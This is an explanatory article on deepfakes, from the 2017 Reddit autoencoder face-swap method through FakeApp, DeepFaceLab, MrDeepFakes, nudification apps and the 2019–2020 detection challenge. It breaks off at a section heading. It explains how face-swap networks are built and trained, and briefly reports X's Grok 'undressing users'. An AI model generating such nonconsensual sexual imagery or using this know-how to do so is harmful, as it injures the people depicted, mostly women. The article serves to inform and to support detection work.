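# Deepfakes: from a 2017 Reddit face-swap tool to a global synthetic-media problem

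## The face-swap method of 2017 and the software built on it

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording of a person made or altered with a neural network, a program that learns its task from examples. The word dates from 2017, when it meant a video in which software had replaced one person's face with another's while keeping the original expression and head position. The first deepfakes were pornographic and showed the faces of famous women who had no part in making them. The term now also covers still pictures and imitated voices, and deepfakes have spread into politics and the harassment of private people.

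The name comes from the Reddit user "deepfakes", whom The Register's *FYI* (2018) identifies as the founder of the forum r/deepfakes. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates the forum's opening to 2 November 2017. On 11 December, the journalist Samantha Cole reported on the face-swap videos for Motherboard, VICE's technology site. The etymology site Wordorigins reprints part of her article in its entry *deepfake* (2026). Cole found the clips believable at a glance but not on close inspection, because the face sometimes slipped out of place, and she thought it striking that they appeared to be one person's work. That person used open-source machine-learning tools such as TensorFlow, which Google provides for free. The source material was usually freely available pictures or video of celebrities, according to The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by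 AI* (2018).

In VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* (2018), Cole later explained the screen name as a play on deep machine learning and fake photos. The name became a common noun within weeks. The Wordorigins entry records the hashtag #DeepFake on Twitter two days after the first Motherboard report, and "deepfakes" used for the videos in Cole's follow-up of 24 January 2018. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Chesney and Citron deliberately broadened the term to cover all highly realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio.

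Before 2017, film studios could already put one actor's face on another, but a few seconds of footage took many months of work, according to *High-Resolution Neural Face Swapping for Visual Effects* (Naruniec, Helminger and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Disney's research studio and ETH Zürich. Computer scientists had made more progress on a related problem, reenactment, in which one person's expressions drive another person's face. Face2Face, a 2016 system by Justus Thies and colleagues, did this in real time with an ordinary camera and without deep learning. *Synthesizing Obama*, a 2017 University of Washington project, generated mouth movements for Barack Obama to match recordings of his voice. Both systems changed the performance but kept the identity on screen, which is the reverse of a face swap.

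The method most similar to the Reddit one came from the chip company Nvidia. Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, assumed that two corresponding pictures, such as the same street in sun and in rain, can share one compact description from which a network can rebuild either one. "Deepfakes" added a program that an amateur could run on a home computer's graphics card (GPU). The manifesto of Faceswap, a volunteer project that grew out of the Reddit thread, describes the earlier academic code as confusing and fragmentary, and credits one individual with making it run.

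### One encoder, two decoders

No academic publication had described the technique when it appeared. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how to detect it, contains the clearest early account.

A face swap puts the face of one person, the source, into a video of another, the target. Software first finds and cuts out the face in every photo of the source and every frame of the target's video. It then aligns the faces, rotating and scaling each one so that the eyes and nose always sit in the same place. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) made about 100,000 fake clips with paid actors at Facebook to help others train detectors. They found, in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, that good alignment improved every method they used. It left the networks free to work on the details of a face and reduced the jitter between frames that often gives a fake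 away.

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses an input and rebuilds it. Its first half, the encoder, reduces a picture to a short list of numbers called the latent code. Its second half, the decoder, turns that list back into a picture. Training repeatedly goes through all the photos, comparing each rebuilt picture with the original and adjusting the network slightly to shrink the difference.

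One could train a separate autoencoder for each person, but then each would develop its own private code and the two would have nothing to exchange. The 2017 method uses a single encoder, $E$, for both people and gives each person a separate decoder: $D_S$ for the source and $D_T$ for the target. If $x_S$ is a photo of the source and $x_T$ a frame of the target, training minimises the sum of two reconstruction errors:

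$$\lvert D_S(E(x_S)) - x_S \rvert + \lvert D_T(E(x_T)) - x_T \rvert$$

The bars stand for the size of the difference over all pixels. (Afchar and colleagues mention the squared distance as the typical choice; the principle is the same.) Once both errors are small, the swap is a matter of plugging the parts together differently:

$$D_S(E(x_T))$$

The target's frame goes in through the shared encoder and comes out through the source's decoder, as the source's face with the target's expression.

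The training loss cannot include this last formula, because nobody has a photograph of the source making exactly the face that the target makes in a given frame, so there is nothing to compare the result with. Training instead uses each picture as its own correct answer, so the method needs no matched pairs of photos. Any few hundred pictures of each person will do, provided that they cover enough angles and expressions.

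Afchar and colleagues offer an intuition for why a combination nobody trained can produce a usable face. Each decoder only ever rebuilds one person, so it can store that person's constant features, such as the shape of the nose, in its own weights. The latent code has little room and need only carry what differs from one photo to the next, which is mostly pose, expression and lighting. Because one encoder serves both people, it tends to encode a head turned to the left the same way for either person.

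Liu and colleagues pointed out that sharing weights does not by itself guarantee that corresponding pictures receive the same code, and they added a second kind of training to push their networks towards it. The Reddit method did not use this extra training. It was probably helped by sharing the whole encoder, where Nvidia's design tied only some layers. The similarity of faces probably helped too, since two aligned human faces are far more alike than a satellite photo and a street map, one of the pairs on which Liu and colleagues tested. If that is right, swaps should work best between people who already look similar. Dolhansky and colleagues matched their actors by appearance because, in their experience, such swaps did work best.

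Later versions also deliberately made the training harder. Naruniec and colleagues describe a 2018 design with the same single encoder and two decoders, in which the developers distorted each input picture and trained the decoder to restore the original. This training prepared the decoder to turn a face with slightly wrong proportions into the right person, which is close to what it must do in a swap.

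The original network was small. Its input was a face image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. In Faceswap's *plugins/train/model/original.py*, a public file based on the code sample from r/deepfakes, four layers of filters turn this image into a 4 by 4 grid with 1,024 values at each point. The next layer condenses those 16,384 values into a latent code of 1,024 numbers, a twelfth as many as in the image (a low-memory setting cuts the code to 512). The network then expands the code to an 8 by 8 grid before the two decoders take over. Each decoder doubles the grid's width and height three times, returning it to 64 by 64.

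The size of the code is a compromise. A code of 1,024 numbers loses fine detail, so the face comes out slightly blurred. A larger code would keep the detail, but Afchar and colleagues report that the output then begins to resemble the input face, because the code also passes the shape of the target's features to the source's decoder.

The decoder outputs a small square image of a face, and the last stage puts it back into the frame. The software reverses the alignment to return the face to its original angle and size, and uses a mask to decide which pixels to replace. A common technique for hiding the seam is Poisson blending, which carries over the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of their colours, so that the new skin takes on the tone of the old. Dolhansky and colleagues found that blending the whole face often produced an average of the two people, so they blended only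 a narrow band along the edge. They also extended the mask over the forehead, whereas the masks in much ready-made software stopped at the eyebrows and could leave a face with two pairs of eyebrows.

Other faults came from the same steps. If a hand or microphone covered part of the face, extraction could fail, and the frame would show the original face, a large blur or a doubled outline. Glasses and extreme angles still caused problems in 2020.

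### The cost of one model per pair

A trained network of this kind works only for the two people it was trained on. That hardly matters to a hobbyist with one celebrity and one video, but the amount of training grows quickly for anyone who wants variety. Dolhansky and colleagues estimated that each pair took about one day on one GPU. Their first group of 857 people contained over 360,000 possible pairs, and training them all would have taken almost 1,000 GPU-years. They trained 6,683 pairs, which took 18 GPU-years spread over more than 800 GPUs.

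Naruniec and colleagues partly solved this problem by keeping the single encoder and attaching one decoder for each person, so that one network could swap any member of the group with any other. It also rendered expressions more faithfully than a network trained on only two people. But every face still had to be in the training data, with enough footage to learn from.

### Autoencoders and GANs

Many accounts mistakenly attribute the early deepfakes to generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network produces pictures, a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The confusion is understandable, because GANs were the most admired image generators of the time. It appears even in *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the best-known face-swapping program. The introduction refers to the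 many GAN-based spoof videos on YouTube, although the program itself uses a GAN only if the user adds one.

The loss function above, unlike a GAN's, contains no discriminator. Dolhansky and colleagues wanted their collection to resemble the fakes in circulation, so they compared autoencoder swaps with three GAN-based methods. The autoencoders gave better results over a wider range of videos with much less adjustment. One GAN method did well in good light and coped best with heads turned far to the side, but its faces looked flat. Another gave everyone similar eyes. The third, built on Nvidia's StyleGAN, gave the worst results, with eyes that wandered in different directions. The team suspected that GANs needed even studio lighting, and that this might explain why most public deepfakes came from autoencoders.

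The builders made these judgements by eye, because the pandemic had delayed a planned study with human viewers. They also give no count to support their statement about public fakes. Still, they had made more face swaps than anyone else who has published on the subject, and the early code supports their claims.

Hobbyists added GANs to their software to reduce the blur. Packt's *Improving DeepFakes with GANs*, a chapter of a programming textbook, describes one such program, faceswap-GAN, which keeps the autoencoder as the generator and adds a discriminator to evaluate its output. When Petrov and colleagues added a GAN to one of their networks, wrinkles and moles looked more realistic, but the error in the angle of the head rose from 1.06 to 1.33. A further constraint on the latent code reduced the error to 0.99.

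### FakeApp and DeepFaceLab

The code that "deepfakes" shared required some programming. In early January 2018 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Cole that such videos would become easy to make in a year or two. By 24 January Cole had counted dozens of people making them.

The main reason was FakeApp, a free Windows program that another Reddit user, "deepfakeapp", had released that month. Users could do everything from preparing the pictures to producing the video without writing code. They still needed an Nvidia graphics card, hundreds or thousands of pictures and several hours of training. The developer told Motherboard that the eventual aim was to let users swap faces by pressing one button, with a public library of networks already trained on particular faces. Reports differ on how closely the developer was connected to "deepfakes". The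 Next Web describes the two as unconnected, while The Register thought they had collaborated to some degree.

Ease of use did not guarantee a good fake. Schulz (2020), in *The Deepfake iPhone Apps Are Here*, recalls an experiment from March 2018 by Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, who fed FakeApp several hundred photos of himself and rented a server to speed things up. After eight hours of training Roose judged that "only the legally blind" would be taken in by one of the results. (Two years later Schulz did about as well in ten minutes with a phone app and a single selfie, thanks to generators that need no training on the person.)

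Other programmers developed the code in the open and continued after Reddit banned the forum in 2018. Faceswap's volunteers started their project under the name "deepfakes" on the code-sharing site GitHub, which they called a "friendly typosquat." According to Faceswap's early project page, the user known as "deepfakes" neither ran nor maintained the project. Faceswap's developers were still updating the original network's file in December 2025.

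DeepFaceLab, whose code also dates from 2018, became the more widely used program, at least according to its developers. It works in three phases: extraction, training and conversion. Extraction finds and aligns faces, and marks any hair, fingers or glasses in front of them so that these do not interfere with training. The training phase offers a choice of two designs. Conversion returns the new face to the frame, matches its skin colour to the target's, blends the edge, and sharpens the result with a separate network that restores some of the lost detail.

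The first, DF, is essentially the 2017 network, with everything up to the latent code shared between the two people and a separate decoder for each. Petrov and colleagues found that it does not carry over enough from the target video, especially the lighting. This is probably because the source's decoder was trained only to rebuild the source's own photos. If those were taken in a bright studio, the decoder has not learned to reproduce the face in a dim bedroom.

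The second design, LIAE, has one encoder and one decoder for both people and moves the separation into the middle. Two intermediate networks sit between encoder and decoder. One of them, InterAB, processes both people's faces; the other, InterB, processes only the target's. The decoder always receives a code in two halves:

- for the source, the InterAB code twice over;
- for the target, the InterAB code followed by the InterB code.

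The decoder thus learns to produce the source's face whenever both halves come from InterAB. To swap faces, the program passes the target's frame through InterAB alone and uses that code for both halves. The decoder, which has also learned what faces look like in the target's lighting, then produces the source's face. In the paper's own tests, LIAE had a head-angle error of 0.91, compared with 1.12 for DF, and adapted better to the shape of the target's face.

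Petrov and colleagues also compared DeepFaceLab with older methods, using 100 frames from each of 500 videos in FaceForensics++, a research collection of manipulated faces. They used a light version of DF with an output of 96 by 96 pixels and no GAN, and limited training to an average of three hours on one GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card sold to gamers. The pose error below measures how far the angle of the head differs from the target's. The landmark error compares the positions of points such as the corners of the mouth, as an approximate measure of expression. Identity distance is calculated with face-recognition software. Lower scores are better on all three measures.

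| Method | Pose error | Landmark error | Identity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original deepfakes method | 4.75 | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Nirkin et al. (2018), based on 3D face models | 6.01 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| DeepFaceLab | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The DeepFaceLab paper concludes that the program retains pose and expression better than both rivals. Its table supports the claim for pose but not for expression, where the method of Yuval Nirkin and colleagues had half DeepFaceLab's error by the paper's own measure.

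In this comparison, DeepFaceLab used the DF design, which has the same shared encoder and paired decoders as the code from Reddit, so a new kind of network cannot explain its fourfold improvement in pose over the original method. The older fakes came ready-made with FaceForensics++, and Petrov and colleagues describe them as low in resolution and inadequately trained. Much of the difference between a poor deepfake of 2017 and a good one of 2020 probably came from improvements such as more thorough training, steadier alignment and cleaner blending, while the underlying idea hardly changed.

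## From Reddit's 2018 ban to fakes made from one photo

The forum r/deepfakes, which gave deepfakes their name, lasted barely three months, and most of its members seem to have joined in the final weeks. On 1 February 2018, Cafolla (2018) reported in *The crackdown on AI-assisted fake porn is starting* that it had over 15,000 subscribers. Six days later it had about 90,000. The first figure may have been some days old, but growth was very fast either way. The increase coincided with heavy press coverage and the release of FakeApp.

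The forum's rules discouraged members from using the faces of minors or non-celebrities, according to The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018). Some makers ignored them. By 26 January, people were making videos of women they knew, according to a Motherboard report cited in Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018). IBTimes UK's *Deepfakes* describes one person who had downloaded hundreds of pictures from a classmate's Instagram and Facebook pages, and another who wanted a video of an ex-girlfriend and had plenty of good photos of her. The need for hundreds of images did little to protect ordinary people, because anyone with a few years of public social media posts had already supplied them.

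### The bans of January and February 2018

The chat service Discord acted first, closing a deepfakes group on 26 January after Business Insider asked about it, according to Sophos News (2018). The group was small, with at least 150 members. Gfycat, which hosted many of the forum's short clips, was deleting them by 31 January. Pornhub told Motherboard on 6 February that it considered deepfakes nonconsensual content and would remove them, and Twitter announced its own ban within about a day. By then, Reddit had left Motherboard's questions unanswered for 12 days, according to Vice's *Twitter Is the Latest Platform to Ban AI-Generated Porn*. Reddit closed r/deepfakes at around 1 p.m. Eastern time on 7 February.

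Reddit rewrote its rules the same day, splitting a single rule on involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors into two. The old wording prohibited nude or sexual images "taken or posted without their permission". Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun* pointed out that this fitted deepfakes badly because the naked body does not belong to the person whose face is on it. The new rule covered images "apparently created or posted" without permission, "including depictions that have been faked". Hern's (2018) *Reddit bans 'deepfakes' face-swap porn community* reported that it also prohibited posting innocent pictures of someone to obtain a fake.

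Reddit also applied the new wording to older forums, including r/CelebFakes, whose members had shared Photoshopped nudes for years. It left up a forum for FakeApp users because no pornography appeared there, so technical advice remained on Reddit after the videos were gone. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) found that makers were already moving to new Discord channels and their own websites.

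Enforcement elsewhere was poor. In April, a search for "deepfake" from Pornhub's homepage still brought up more than 70 videos, according to a BuzzFeed report cited in The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* (2018). Gfycat had advertised software that would recognise celebrity faces, but about half a year after its purge, several of the best-known clips remained at their original addresses. The company told a reporter that scanning its 40 million older files would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The reporter then re-uploaded one of the banned clips, which was still up several hours later, according to Vice's *Gfycat’s AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn’t Working*.

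Before the ban, members of r/deepfakes had defended the technology. In a widely shared post that Hern quotes, one wrote that nothing could have stopped it, and that bad actors would find it much harder to misuse if it was "in the hands of everyone" rather than a few.

This argument has some merit when the harm is deception, since a public that knows how easily video can be faked should be harder to fool. It fails for pornography, which can do harm without fooling anyone. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which viewers often knew that the videos were fake and did not care, while the women in them suffered trauma and lost reputation and money regardless of how realistic the videos were. Wide access to FakeApp gave women no way to defend themselves and allowed many more people to target them.

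The members' own arguments also undercut the claim that fakes were harmless. Farokhmanesh's *Deepfakes Are Disappearing From Parts of the Web* describes a dispute in which some members accepted fakes of celebrities but objected to fakes of private people and small YouTubers. The sociologist Katherine Cross told Farokhmanesh that if the makers truly thought the videos were unreal, they would not mind making them of people they knew.

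### MrDeepFakes, 2018 to 2025

Eight days after Reddit's ban, a new website, MrDeepFakes, became the community's centre. It combined a pornographic video site with a forum for technical help and commissions. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, collected its forum posts up to August 2021. From the start of 2020 the forum averaged 724.5 posts a month, about 9.5% of what r/deepfakes had produced at its peak in January 2018. Judged by discussion alone, Reddit's ban substantially curbed the community, at least for three years. But newcomers could easily find the new site. DeepFaceLab's public code page linked to it eight times, and more than half of the 30 YouTube tutorials the team sampled linked to DeepFaceLab or its sister program.

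The site grew after 2021. When Han and colleagues copied its public records in late 2023, it held 42,986 sexual deepfake videos from 1,880 uploaders, with more than 1.5 billion views. Requests for paid work had more than tripled in about two years. In 58 posts that mentioned a price, offers averaged $87.50 per video and ranged from $1 to $1,500.

The site officially allowed videos only of celebrities, which it defined by follower counts such as 100,000 on Instagram. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often. Women made up 95.3% of them, and 271 people, or 14%, fell far below the site's own threshold. The team found no online presence for 29. Two uploaders had together posted over 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom had few or no followers. Some of the 271 may have deleted their accounts because of the videos, which would make the 14% too high.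 But the team checked only the more frequently depicted half of the site's targets, and private people are more likely to be in the other half.

MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reports that the site's notice cited the permanent withdrawal of a "critical service provider" and a loss of data. By then the site had more than 650,000 users and two billion views, according to CBC News figures repeated in Patriquin's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site* (2025). The closure came a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images, though nobody has confirmed that the bill caused it.

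Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the two events together reduced activity on three other websites, which they followed for 48 weeks. For each site, they built a "synthetic control", a mix of ordinary pornography categories on the same site, weighted to track the deepfake category's weekly activity before the House vote. The estimated effect is the gap between the deepfake category and this mix after the vote.

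Posting exceeded the control on all three sites. One site's deepfake section gained about 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than its control. The weekly gap was about 103 posts for a second site's "AI-generated" category and about 3,294 for an adult request board on a large anonymous forum. To check whether these gaps were noise, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each ordinary category as if it had been the one affected. None diverged as much relative to how closely it had matched its control beforehand.

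They interpret the result mainly as displacement from MrDeepFakes to other places, but this is less certain than the finding that activity did not fall. Activity on the first site had begun to diverge from the comparison in mid-March, weeks before either event. Image generators were also improving during 2025, which would increase deepfake posts but not ordinary pornography, so the comparison cannot distinguish this effect from displacement. On the second site, two categories closer to the subject, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", showed no significant change.

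### What the counts measure

The most quoted statistic about deepfakes, that 96% of them are pornographic, comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini et al., 2019), a report by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold detection technology. The report counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, up from 7,964 in December 2018. Of the 2019 videos, 13,254 were on websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites.

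The method was biased towards pornography. The team found the dedicated sites through Google and through links on deepfake forums, and counted everything on them. On YouTube, a search for "deepfake" mostly returned videos about deepfakes, so the team counted only channels that specialised in making them, and would have missed a political fake posted from an ordinary account. The sources were also all in English, and Ajder told IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that the team had largely skipped the dark web. The 96% therefore covers only collections that a searcher could find in 2019, and it is little guide to deepfakes now.

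Ajder and colleagues also reported that every person in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman, and that 99% of them worked in entertainment. But they identified people by looking up names from video titles in Wikidata, a public database of notable people and things, which would miss private individuals such as classmates. In January 2019, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) had already described a growing number of fakes of coworkers, classmates and friends, at a going rate of about $20.

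In a recent study, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro drew 1,000 opening posts at random from the adult request board and read the titles and text without looking at the pictures. They classed 86.1% as requests for AI-made sexual images of a real person. Most of those people appeared to be private individuals, whom the posters described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

| Count | Unit | Result | People depicted |
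|---|---|---|---|
| Ajder and colleagues, June–July 2019 | Deepfake videos on sites and channels found by search | 14,678, of which 96% pornographic | Women only in the pornography analysed; 99% entertainers |
| Han and colleagues, October–November 2023 | Videos on MrDeepFakes | 42,986 | Among the 1,942 most frequent, 95.3% women and about 14% far below the site's celebrity threshold |
| Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, November 2024–September 2025 | 1,000 opening posts on one request board | 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes | Mostly private individuals |

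These rows do not show a trend, because a video site for celebrity fakes and a board for personal requests attract different people. None of the three shows how many people have been targeted in total. Still, private victims, whom Deeptrace's method could not detect, are the majority in the place where someone looked for them.

### From hundreds of photos to one

Because the 2017 network stored the source's face in its decoder's weights, every new source meant fresh photos and fresh training. Later face-swap models move the identity out of the weights and into the input. A face-recognition network $R$ turns one photo of the source, $x_S$, into a short list of numbers that describes who the person is. A generator $G$ then combines that list with the target's frame, $x_T$:

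$$G(x_T, R(x_S))$$

The developers train the generator $G$ once, on a very large number of people. Part of the training penalises $G$ when the recognition network would not identify the face in the output as the source. Once $G$ can do this for thousands of faces, it can usually do it for a face it has never seen, so the user doesn't have to train anything. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) calls the older kind of generation, which is tied to one identity, "closed-world" and the newer kind "open-world".

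Diffusion models go further, since they can make a whole picture and not only a face. Training starts from a real image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so the image gradually disappears into the noise. The network receives $x_t$ and estimates $\epsilon$. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. A written description or a photograph can be supplied as an extra input to steer the result. When a model of this kind alters a photo of a clothed person, it fills in a body that is likely given its training pictures and attaches it to the real face, without recovering anything about the person's real body.

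Voice cloning changed in a similar way. A network trained on many speakers condenses a short recording into a description of the voice, and a speech generator uses that description to read any text in that voice.

Some makers still train on one person to get a closer likeness, but they now adjust an existing diffusion model and share the resulting variant. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted 810 variants of the image model Stable Diffusion made to depict identifiable people, 7.3% of those examined on two platforms. Few carried a sexual label, which the study suggests may reflect makers' efforts to stay within platform rules. A variant that can draw a woman's face in any scene can be used for pornography without such a label. Likewise, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 289 paid requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for men on one model-sharing site,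 and only 24 of these requests were openly sexual.

### Nudification apps, schools and Grok

DeepNude was an early sign of how much would change once a tool needed no training on the victim. The program took a photo of a clothed woman and returned a fake nude in 30 seconds. It did not work on men, because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women. According to Ajder and colleagues, the website opened on 23 June 2019, and Motherboard criticised it in an article on 27 June. Within a day of the article, so many people had visited that the site went offline. Its makers counted 95,464 active users that month, declared that the world was "not ready", and withdrew the program. Others repackaged it almost at once, some charging $1 a photo, and in July the original makers sold the business for $30,000.

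Chronicallyonlinemag's *Artificial Exploitation* reports that in October 2023 classmates targeted more than 30 teenage girls at a New Jersey high school with deepfakes. The 2017 method would have required hundreds of photos of each girl and a separate round of training for each, or roughly a month on one graphics card for thirty victims. At DeepNude's speed, thirty pictures take 15 minutes. A teenager could now target a whole class without the skill and patience that had once limited deepfakes to hobbyists.

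In January 2024, sexual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift circulated for days on X, formerly Twitter, despite her fame and the platform's rules against them. One post reportedly reached 45 million views before it was removed, and the images' spread slowed only when X temporarily blocked searches for her name, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*.

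By early 2026, Grok, the AI model built into X, was "undressing users", in the words of Science Friday. Earlier makers had to find a specialised service, give it a photo and post the result elsewhere. X had the victim's photo, the generator and the audience all in one place. The company had banned such images since 2018, when it was still called Twitter, but now also supplied a tool for making them.

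### Fraud and elections

One of the earliest reported deepfake frauds took place in March 2019. The head of a British energy firm sent $243,000 to a supposed Hungarian supplier after a phone call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of the German parent company, including the accent. The insurer Euler Hermes covered the loss and attributed the call to synthetic audio. The payment is well documented, but Ajder and colleagues note that nobody released a recording of the call, so the caller could have been a skilled human impersonator.

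Fraudsters have since used politicians' likenesses for the same purpose. During Canada's 2025 election, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025) identified more than 40 Facebook pages running adverts for fraudulent investment platforms, and seven deepfake videos in which Mark Carney, the prime minister, appeared to promote the platforms in fake news broadcasts. The fraudsters used the election to target people's savings.

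Evidence that a deepfake has changed an election result is hard to find. In 2019 Siddharth Garg, a researcher at New York University, told IEEE Spectrum that the "apocalypse" was "a little overhyped". Simple editing was then a more common political trick than deepfakes. The best-known example was a video of Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, slowed down to make her sound drunk. It had over 6.3 million views on Twitter by the end of July 2019.

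Convincing political fakes have become much easier to make since then, and some reach large audiences. In 2025 a fake video of Carney passed two million views before its removal, according to DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025). DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, thought alarmed viewers in the United States had helped the video spread. Those viewers could not vote in Canada, so view counts are a poor measure of electoral effect.

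The clearest early political damage came from videos in which experts found no manipulation. In late 2018, after President Ali Bongo of Gabon had been out of sight for months, the government released a New Year's address to show that he was well. He looked odd, and opponents called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited his appearance as proof that something was wrong. Forensic analysis found no sign of tampering, and the government later said that Bongo had had a stroke. In Malaysia in June 2019, a minister and his supporters dismissed a sex tape as a deepfake, but experts again found no evidence that it was.

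Gazis and colleagues call the advantage that public figures gain from such doubt the "liar's dividend", though in Gabon the accusers benefited. Whoever benefits, the doubt counts against the part of the Reddit defence that had seemed plausible. Knowing that anyone can fake a video may make people harder to deceive, but it also gives them a reason to reject real footage.

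## Detecting deepfakes, from the 2019 challenge to today's tests

Forensic experts examined the Gabonese and Malaysian videos one at a time. Dolhansky and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for the hundreds of thousands of videos people upload every day, so platforms need software that detects fakes automatically.

The first detectors looked for particular mistakes. In 2018 Yuezun Li and colleagues proposed detecting fakes by checking whether the face blinked. Fakes often didn't, probably because published photographs rarely show people with their eyes shut. Other detectors looked for the seam where software had blended the new face into the frame. Such cues stop working over time because makers who know about a fault can correct it, for example by adding training photos with closed eyes. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) lists unnatural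 blinking among the faults that newer generators have largely overcome.

Researchers then stopped choosing the cues themselves and trained neural networks on labelled examples. FaceForensics++, a dataset published by Andreas Rössler and colleagues in 2019, contained 1,000 genuine videos and 4,000 fakes made with four methods, so researchers could compare detectors on the same material. But a network trained on such examples learns whatever separates the two groups, including quirks of those four methods. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), Miyachi and Uys describe the early detectors as overfitted to such traces. Dolhansky and colleagues also noted that detectors trained on FaceForensics++ usually failed on deepfakes from the internet.

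### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In September 2019 Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, the non-profit Partnership on AI and several universities announced a public contest to build better deepfake detectors. It ran from 11 December 2019 to 31 March 2020 and offered $1 million in prizes. The 2,114 teams submitted more than 35,000 models, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

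Facebook's researchers filmed 3,426 paid actors, all of whom had agreed to let software alter their faces. They used 960 of the actors in the finished collection of 128,154 ten-second clips, of which about 104,500 were fake. Most of the fakes were autoencoder swaps like those of 2017. No actor appeared in more than one part of the collection, so a detector could not score well by remembering faces:

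- The training set had 119,154 clips of 486 people, and 84% of the clips were fake.
- The public test, which determined the leaderboard during the contest, had 4,000 clips of 214 people, half of them fake.
- The hidden test, which decided the prizes, had 10,000 clips, half of them fake. In 5,000 clips the remaining 260 actors appeared. The other 5,000 came from the internet and do not count towards the 128,154.

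The organisers also altered about 79% of the actors' test clips, for instance by blurring them, lowering the frame rate or laying text over them. The hidden test added changes that no contestant had seen, including two social media face filters. A flower crown, which covers only part of the forehead, caused more errors than a dog mask over the nose and mouth. The organisers pasted the logos of YouTube deepfake channels on some genuine clips to expose any model that had learned to recognise the channels instead of the fakes.

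The best score on the public leaderboard was 82.56% accuracy. On the hidden test, the winner, Selim Seferbekov, reached 65.18%. These scores came from different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much any one detector's accuracy fell. Seferbekov had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had ranked 37th.

The decline of a single detector is visible in its log loss, the measure that the organisers used for ranking. A detector gives each clip a probability of being fake. If $q_i$ is the probability that it gave to the correct answer for clip $i$, the log loss over $N$ clips is

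$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i$$

Lower is better, and a model that answers 50% every time scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Seferbekov's model scored 0.198 on the contest's own clips, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of 82%. On the internet clips it scored 0.661, which corresponds to 52%. Almost all of its advantage over guessing had gone. (About 40% of the submissions scored worse than 0.69 on the hidden test as a whole.)

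Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so it makes the failure look slightly worse than it was. The AUC, a more lenient measure, is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Dolhansky and colleagues report an AUC of 0.734 for the best models on the internet clips, and take it as proof that training on their actors carries over to real deepfakes. It does, but not well enough to act on the results. When the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the internet fakes, only 54% of the clips the winning model flagged were fake, compared with about half if it had flagged every clip.

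### Why accuracy misleads when fakes are rare

Half of the clips in the hidden test were fake. In real traffic, Dolhansky and colleagues suggest, the proportion may be below one in a million, and then even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than catches. They therefore proposed a weighted precision:

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + \alpha\,FP}$$

$TP$ is the number of fakes the detector catches, and $FP$ is the number of genuine clips it wrongly flags. The factor $\alpha$ is how many times rarer fakes are, relative to genuine clips, in real traffic than in the test. When $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives ordinary precision, the share of flagged clips that are fake.

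A hypothetical detector is tested on 5,000 fake and 5,000 genuine clips. It catches 4,500 of the fakes and raises 50 false alarms, so its accuracy is 94.5% and its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 4,500 / 4,550, or 98.9%. If genuine clips are 100 times as common as fakes in real traffic, the detector raises 5,000 false alarms for every 4,500 fakes it catches, and precision falls to 47%. If they are a million times as common, about one alarm in 11,000 is correct.

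When Facebook's team evaluated the contest entries, it counted each false positive 100 times ($\alpha = 100$), and precision dropped steeply. This matters more to a platform that scans everything than to a fact-checker who examines only clips that somebody already suspects.

### Fakes collected from circulation

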